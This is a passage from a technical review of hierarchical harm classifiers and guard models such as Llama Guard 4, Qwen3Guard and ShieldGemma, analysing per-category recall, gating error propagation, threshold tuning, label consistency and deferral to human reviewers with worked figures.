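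LionGuard 2 computes its safe-or-unsafe score separately from its category scores, so the two can disagree. Across five benchmarks with 43,075 items, it labelled 4.19% "unsafe" although no category passed the threshold. It labelled another 0.70% "safe" although a category did pass. *LionGuard 2* describes this pattern as conservative and concludes that no harmful text escapes, but that holds only if the 0.70%, about 300 items, are all harmless. The published safe-or-unsafe F1 doesn't use the category scores, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would receive a flag with no category attached.

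### Detection rates for each kind of harm

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) show in *BELLS-O* what an overall recall figure can hide. They tested 24 systems on 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of 11 harms and 300 benign ones. A harmful prompt counts as detected if the system judges it harmful, so the results give safe-or-unsafe recall for each harm. For a gated system such as Llama Guard 4, this is the gate's recall by category.

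| | All harms | Hate speech | Self-harm | Physical harm | Manipulation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict mode | 94.9% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 64.4% | 66.6% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 74.1% | 76.0% | 87.4% | 95.0% | 38.0% | 46.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 42.2% | 64.2% | 87.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
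| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 18.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 4 caught only 42.2% of the hate speech prompts, so it could have correctly labeled at most that share as hate. Its average recall of 70.4% also depends on each harm making up an equal share of the harmful prompts. If hate speech made up 60% of them and the other harms split the rest equally, overall recall would drop to about 55%.

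Low scores have different causes. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for manipulation or privacy, which probably accounts for many of its misses in those areas. ShieldGemma does have a hate speech policy, so a missing category can't explain its 3.0% score on hate speech. Most of the hate speech prompts were statements rather than requests, which may have made them harder for some systems.

Waibl and colleagues define a blind spot as a category in which a system's detection rate is at least 20 points below its overall rate. They found 30 cases, counting tests on prompts and on responses separately. With about 100 examples per category, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so some cases near the cutoff may be due to chance.

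These results don't measure whether a system names the right harm. Unlike the detection rates, the false-alarm rates also aren't divided by category, because they come from one shared set of 300 clearly benign prompts. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on that set, but the 95% interval still allows a true rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, on a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 93% of its flags would be wrong.

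### A detailed taxonomy with a two-way score

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two guard models for prompts, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The developers generated the training data from 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, and the models choose among 75 labels that combine a verdict with a policy. For the benchmarks, the developers reduced these labels to "safe" or "unsafe", so the smaller model's average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 does not measure whether it names the right policy.

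F1 also combines misses and false alarms, so it can hide large changes in either. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two sets of English error rates for the larger model. One has a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, and the other has 3.5% and 9.6%. Both come with an F1 of 92.1, so readers can't use it to tell which set is right.

The smaller model's average false-alarm rate across all languages, 23.9%, hides a much higher rate in Indic languages, where it wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts. It missed 5.8% of harmful prompts in those languages, for an F1 of 66.2. These figures imply that about 43% of the prompts were harmful. With that mix, a system that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 60.

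Benchmark labels can be wrong too. The developers reviewed 1,420 of their models' apparent errors against their own policies and judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of cases, the model wrong in 45.6% and the rest ambiguous. They judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of apparent misses, including a request for a joke about men that it had labelled harmful, but in only 3% of apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

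The developers consider the corrected figures conservative because they didn't review every failure. But they reviewed only failures, which can bias the result in the model's favour. In the invented 200-item test, suppose reviewers find that 15 of the 20 missed items were benign. Recall rises from 80% to 94%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 9%. The annotators may also have wrongly labelled 10 of the 80 detected items as harmful, but a review of failures would miss these errors because the model's answers match the labels. Correcting them too would lower recall only slightly, to 93%, but raise the false-alarm rate to 16%.

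Some disagreements come from different ideas of what a guard should detect. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats a stand-alone insult as outside the model's task because it doesn't ask for harmful help. By that reasoning, the model could mark the Ardan message as safe, since it contains a threat but no request. A benchmark for hateful speech would count that as a miss.

### What each score hides in each design

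The table covers three designs: a flat model that chooses one label from a list including "safe", a gated system, and a system that scores every category separately.

| Score | Flat, one label | Gated | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-or-unsafe verdict, or highest category score | Wrong categories | Wrong categories, and which harms the gate misses most | Wrong categories, and contradictions between parent and child |
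| One category against all others | Whether the model missed or misnamed an item | Misses at the gate, if the test bypasses it | Total false alarms from all detectors together |
| One category against benign items only | Confusion between harms | Confusion between harms, and misses at the gate if the test bypasses it | Confusion between harms, and total false alarms |
| Category accuracy among flagged items | Missed harms and false alarms | Everything the gate blocks, and its false alarms | Harms that no detector flags, and false alarms |
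| Child accuracy when the true parent is given | Mistakes between "safe" and harmful, and between parents | The gate's misses and false alarms | The parent detector's errors, and contradictions |
| End-to-end accuracy | Whether a wrong label was close or far off | Which step failed | Which label was missing or extra |
| Hierarchical precision and recall | How many items are completely right | Which step failed, and how many items are completely right | Contradictions, because the formula adds missing parents |

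## How can error propagation be reduced, and at what cost?

A developer can lower the gate's threshold so that it misses fewer threats, but it will also pass many more harmless messages. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, 30 of which contain threatening hate, the gate had a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall to 0.98 and the false-alarm rate to 0.05, and the child step stays the same.

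| | Original gate | Looser gate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that reach the child step | 1,151 | 5,158 |
| Threats caught, out of 30 | 24.3 | 26.5 |
| False alarms | 112 | 513 |
| Precision | 18% | 5% |

Each extra threat caught comes with about 185 extra false alarms, and the child step runs 4.5 times as often. Even if the gate missed nothing, the number of threats caught would rise only to 27, because the child step misses a tenth of the threats it receives.

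Lim and colleagues tested three remedies for blocking, including lower thresholds, on Reuters news stories. All three reduced blocking and improved accuracy, and a method called restricted voting worked best.

### Setting the thresholds together

Loosening only the gate is rarely the best use of extra false alarms. Suppose the scores at each step follow normal curves of equal width, as in the ShieldGemma calculation, so each step has a fixed trade-off between recall and false alarms. If reviewers can handle only the original 112 false alarms, a looser gate requires a stricter child step.

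| Gate's false-alarm rate | Gate's recall | Child step's false-alarm rate | Child step's recall | Threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 57% | 99.7% | 20.9 |
| 0.5% | 85% | 18% | 95% | 24.2 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 24.3 |
| 5% | 98% | 2.2% | 71% | 20.7 |

The original setting is close to the best available for 112 false alarms. If reviewers can handle 513, the developer should loosen both steps. A gate at 2% and a child step at 24% would catch about 27.3 threats, compared with 26.5 from loosening the gate alone.

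Son, Baek and colleagues (2022) automated this kind of search in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*. Their method is for platforms that receive separate scores for subtasks, such as detecting weapons or rude gestures, and combine them with AND and OR into one decision. It adjusts all the thresholds together to maximise recall, with a penalty whenever precision falls below a target. A gate in a hierarchy works like an AND, since a message gets the label "threatening hate" only if both steps accept it, although the subtasks in the paper aren't nested.

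The method was tested on a Korean hate-speech dataset with nine subtasks, and a comment was flagged if any subtask gave a positive result. The table shows recall at three precision targets, with the joint method using the best of three penalty settings.

| Target precision | Thresholds set jointly | Thresholds set one at a time | Model trained for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 90.7% |
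| 95% | 85.1% | 48.8% | 86.9% |
| 97.5% | 74.5% | 32.2% | 78.6% |

Joint thresholds performed almost as well as a purpose-trained model without retraining, although that model did better at the two stricter targets. An AND rule, which let the system clear a comment as harmless only if all nine subtasks were negative, was much harder to satisfy. Under that rule, the best joint setting cleared 16.8% of harmless comments at 95% precision.

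Son and colleagues also used 23,596 items from the social platform Azar. At 98.5% precision, joint thresholds raised recall by 6.5% relative to thresholds chosen by experts. A recall of 60%, for example, would rise to about 64%, but the actual values are confidential. The study doesn't describe testing the chosen thresholds on separate items, so the gains might shrink on new content.

The main drawback is the amount of labelled data needed. At the rate in the worked example, a random sample of 100,000 messages supplies only 30 threats for choosing thresholds. The developer also has to repeat the search when an update changes the scores.

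### Multiplying probabilities

A gate at 0.5 treats a hate score of 0.49 exactly like one of 0.01. A developer can preserve the difference by multiplying probabilities:

score for threatening hate = P(hate) × P(threatening | hate).

Suppose the Ardan message has a 0.4 probability of being hate and, if it is hate, a 0.95 probability of being threatening. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.38, so a threshold of 0.3 catches the message, while a gate requiring a hate probability of 0.5 would miss it. The same threshold would also flag a harmless song lyric with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.9, which the gate would have left unflagged. A threat with a hate probability of 0.05 still goes undetected, because the product can't exceed either factor.

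Dumais and Chen, in *Hierarchical Classification of Web Content* (2000), compared the two rules on summaries of web pages, with 13 broad categories and 150 narrower ones. They first converted the classifiers' scores into probabilities comparable across categories. The rules were equally accurate, but the gate needed only 14% to 16% as many comparisons.

This suggests that multiplying probabilities doesn't recover many errors by itself. Every page in that test belonged to some category, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about a gate that must reject mostly harmless messages. The extra computation could also be larger in moderation. In the worked example, the child step would have to score all 100,000 messages instead of 1,151.

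### A direct detector for a severe harm

For a rare but serious category, a developer can run a separate detector on every message and flag whatever either the detector or the gated path catches. If their misses are independent,

combined recall = 1 − (1 − path recall) × (1 − detector's recall).

The gated path in the example has a recall of 0.81. The direct detector considered earlier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. Together they would have a recall of 1 − 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.981.

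| | Threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gated path alone | 24.3 | 112 |
| Direct detector alone | 27 | 100 |
| Both, with independent errors | 29.4 | 212 |
| Both, possible range | 27 to 30 | 112 to 212 |

If the gated path misses every threat that the detector misses, the combination catches no more than the detector alone. This could happen if both use similar models and neither recognises threats that contain no slurs.

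The developer could instead lower the detector's threshold until it raises 212 false alarms by itself. Under the same normal curves, it would then catch about 28 threats. At the same number of false alarms, the combination does better only if the gated path catches more than about a third of the threats that the detector misses at its original threshold. A developer can measure this share on labelled threats before paying for two systems.

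Restricted voting also lets messages bypass a gate. According to Silla and Freitas, it adds classifiers that connect a category directly to its grandparent, so that a lower classifier can assess a message before its parent rejects it. Adding these classifiers for every category would make false alarms accumulate again, so restricted voting makes most sense for a few severe harms.

### Making parent and child agree

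When a system scores parent and child categories separately, it may assign a child label without its parent label. Its developer can remove this contradiction with a rule that either adds the parent label or removes the child label.

In the earlier example of 100 threatening messages, the endpoint flags both categories for 75, only hate for 5, only threatening hate for 10 and neither for 10. Suppose it also flags 50 harmless messages as threatening hate, and 20 of those as hate too.

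| Rule | Threats flagged as threatening hate | Threats flagged as hate | Harmless messages flagged as threatening hate | The same 50 messages flagged as hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Turn the parent on | 85 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Turn the child off | 75 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Turning the parent on recovers 10 cases of hate but adds 30 false alarms to the parent category. Turning the child off removes those 30 false alarms from the child category but loses 10 threats, because the parent again gates the child. Both rules produce fully consistent labels, so a developer can't use consistency to decide which is better.

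Neither rule is safe if the definitions aren't truly nested, as with OpenAI's "self-harm/intent". Turning the child off could then hide a correct warning.

### Building consistency into the network

A network can also learn with the consistency rule in place. In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020) added a final layer that sets each category's score to the highest raw score among that category and its descendants. If the Ardan message has raw scores of 0.4 for hate and 0.9 for threatening hate, its final score for hate is 0.9. If all categories use the same threshold, the network can't flag a child category without its parent.

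This layer causes a problem if developers train the network with an ordinary loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a message is a hateful insult without a threat, and its raw scores are 0.1 for hate and 0.3 for threatening hate. The layer sets the final hate score to 0.3, taken from a child category that doesn't apply. Training can then improve the hate score by raising the score for threatening hate, which should be low.

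Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss to prevent this. For a parent B and a child A, let h be the raw scores, and let y be 1 if the message belongs to a category and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for the parent is

−y_B ln(max(h_B, y_A h_A)) − (1 − y_B) ln(1 − max(h_B, h_A)).

If the message belongs to the parent, the child's score counts towards the parent only when the message also belongs to the child. For the insult, the slope with respect to the raw score for threatening hate is about −1.9 under the ordinary loss, so training raises that score, and about +1.4 under the new loss, so training lowers it. The slope for the raw hate score changes from 0 to −10, so training now raises that score, as it should.

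The network can still learn to rely on a child category's output where that works better. If the hate output is poor at recognising threats without slurs, the output for threatening hate can detect them, and the hate output can specialise in other messages.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested the network on 20 datasets: 16 on gene function, three of images and one of emails. It had the highest area under the precision-recall curve on 17 of them. On the emails it scored 0.756, compared with 0.724 for the next-best model, but on most of the gene datasets its lead was under 0.01.

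Another experiment separated the effects of the layer and the loss on eight gene datasets. Turning off child classes after ordinary training gave an average area of 0.225. Training with the new layer and an ordinary loss gave 0.237, and adding the new loss raised it to 0.241. Most of the improvement therefore came from using child predictions to support parent predictions, instead of using parent predictions to block child predictions.

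These scores pool all categories, so they don't show whether rare child categories benefited. In *GHiML*, Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026) warn that easily ranked negatives can inflate pooled scores when a hierarchy has many rare categories. They used the 2020 network to classify seabed images and call it the predominant framework for such tasks. They also report that hierarchical methods still detect deep, rare categories poorly.

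Even consistent scores can produce contradictory flags if a child category has a lower threshold than its parent. Xu and colleagues prevent this by keeping each parent's threshold no higher than those of its descendants. If a developer wants to flag threatening hate at 0.3, the threshold for hate must be 0.3 or lower, which means more false alarms for hate.

The method requires training data labelled at every level and the ability to train the model. Developers who use OpenAI's endpoint can apply the highest-score rule to its output, but they can't retrain the model behind it with the new loss.

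### Removing a badly placed parent

A gate may perform badly because its category groups things that have little in common. Naik and Rangwala (2017), in *Inconsistent Node Flattening for Improving Top-down Hierarchical Classification*, remove such categories. They train a classifier for every category and measure its loss on held-out data. If a parent category's loss is far above the average for the tree, they delete the category, attach its children to the level above and retrain the system.

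The table shows macro-F1 on three datasets for the original tree, the modified tree and a flat classifier.

| Dataset | Original tree | Modified tree | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of microalgae | 44.5 | 51.9 | 54.2 |
| Patents | 42.5 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Web pages | 30.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Removing parent categories helped on all three datasets, but the flat classifier was still better on the microalgae. The modified tree did best on the web pages, where most categories had ten training examples or fewer. It scored 28.8 to the flat classifier's 27.0 on web categories with at most five examples, but 69.4 to 71.4 on those with more than 50. Severe harms often have few examples, so a well-chosen parent category may help a model learn them.

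Naik and Rangwala attribute the improvement to fewer errors near the top, where they removed the most parents. Their counts only partly support this. On a set of 1,006 medical images, errors at the first level fell from 214 to 203, while errors by the last level fell from 274 to 227, so most of the reduction came from below the first level.

A top level based on severity, like the one in BLM-Guard, would be a natural candidate for removal from a harm taxonomy. The system could classify the specific violation first and then look up its severity, so reviewers would still see both labels. Removing the safe-or-unsafe gate would be a much bigger change, because every harm detector would then run on every harmless message.

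### Stopping at the parent or asking a person

If a system is confident that a message is hateful but unsure what kind of hate it is, it can stop at "hate". *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Text Classification* (2018) bases this decision on normalised entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the m children of a category:

entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_m log q_m) / log m.

If threatening and derogatory hate each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1, the maximum. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it is about 0.29. With an entropy limit of 0.8, the system would stop at "hate" in the first case and choose a child category in the second.

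*Confident AI* (2022) uses a bottom-up method instead. It starts with the most likely narrow category and moves up the tree until the total probability of the categories below reaches a threshold. Suppose a message has a 0.40 probability of being threatening hate, 0.35 of being derogatory hate, 0.15 of being a threat under violence and 0.10 of being safe. With a threshold of 0.7, the method returns "hate" because the two hate categories total 0.75. If the threshold is 0.8, it moves up to the root and returns "unknown".

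Replacing a narrow category with a broader one that contains it keeps a correct answer correct and may make a wrong answer correct. Summing the narrow categories' probabilities gives a reliable total for the broader category only if all the probabilities are well calibrated, including those of unlikely categories.

This method also helps when the probability of harm is split between categories, making "safe" the most likely single answer, as in the Hi-Guard example of a post with a 40% chance of being safe. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would return "unknown", and a person could check the post.

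The drawback is less specific labels. As *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) points out, a broad label can be correct but less informative, so the scoring must penalise vague answers. A threat labelled only "hate" might wait in a slower review queue. Training can instead discourage confusion between sibling categories, as Li and colleagues did with Hi-Guard's reward. This is meant to keep the specific label, but it can't recover posts that the filter has already cleared.

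Hatami and colleagues send uncertain items to people. At each level, they divide the chosen category's score by the total for its siblings. They then add these ratios across levels, giving more weight to levels where the classifier is usually accurate. If the sum is too low, the system rejects the label, and a person can assign one instead.

Rejecting doubtful labels raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.2 points on three ways of categorising Reuters stories, counting only the stories that the system still labelled. Between 75% and 96% of the rejected labels were wrong. Hatami and colleagues describe the rejected share as a few per cent, but their figures suggest that it was between 14% and 30%, and people would have to label those stories. The system rejected 602 to 794 stories per task, and accuracy before rejection was 40% to 43%. Given the gain in accuracy, each test must have contained roughly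 2,700 to 4,200 stories.

Human reviewers can find threats that a gate misses only if they also read some of the messages it rejects. In the worked example, they could read the about 4,007 messages that pass the looser gate but not the original one. These messages contain 2.4 threats and 11 other cases of hate, so reviewers would read about 1,670 messages for each threat they found.

### Checking each level before going further

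The procedure in *HCRE*, the relation classifier described earlier, tests each choice before moving down the tree. At every level, the language model picks its best and second-best options. It then answers three more versions of the question:

1. The children of the best option replace it in the list.
2. The children of the second-best option replace it.
3. Both options give way to their children.

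The system accepts the original choice if at least two of the three answers agree with it or one of its children. Otherwise it removes that choice from the options and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of rounds. A clear match at a lower level can therefore correct a doubtful choice above it.

| Level | Correct without checks | Correct with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 68.9% |
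| 3 | 31.3% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 55.2% |

The first level works like a moderation gate, because it decides whether the documents show any listed relation between two things. About 94% of the test items have no such relation. The accuracies in the table must cover only the items that do have one, because such high error rates across all items would be incompatible with the published F1 scores. The first row therefore gives the gate's recall.

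The whole improvement comes from the gate. Among items that passed it, the share with the correct final label fell from 81% to 76%, perhaps because the newly admitted items were harder to label.

The checks also caused many more false alarms. The F1 score for detecting any relation rose from 47.3 to 58.2, but combined with the recall figures, this implies that precision fell from about 74% to 49%. Among the 38,182 items without a relation, false alarms would have risen from about 300 (0.8%) to about 1,970 (5.2%).

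Much of the gain could therefore come from a looser gate. If the gate's scores followed normal curves of equal width, lowering its threshold to allow the same 5.2% false-alarm rate would raise recall from 35% to about 65% without any checks. Recall with the checks was 73%, so on this assumption they added only about 8 of the 38 points gained. *HCRE* doesn't include a comparison at equal false-alarm rates.

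The full system made 152,663 model calls, compared with 40,740 for a flat version that chose from all 277 relations at once. The full system's prompts were much shorter, so the average time per item rose only from 0.21 to 0.29 seconds. A harm taxonomy with about a dozen categories already has a short prompt, so the extra calls would probably slow a guard model down more.

The benefit also varied between models. Replacing the flat version with the full system raised the F1 score for naming relations from 38.1 to 45.4 with Llama 3.1, but only from 36.1 to 37.3 with a Qwen model of similar size. The gain was under one point on the test set of another dataset, where both related things appear in the same document.

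A guard model could apply the same idea by answering "safe or unsafe?" and then choosing from a list that replaces "unsafe" with specific harms. This might help with the Ardan message if the model recognises a threat more easily than it recognises harm in general. But harmful messages are much rarer than relations were in this test. If the same error rates applied to the 100,000-message example, the checks would raise the number of hateful messages passing the gate from 59 to 124 out of 170, and the number of harmless ones from about 800 to 5,200. To find out whether the checks are worth the extra false alarms, a developer would need to compare them with a lower threshold on the same messages, at the same false-alarm rate.
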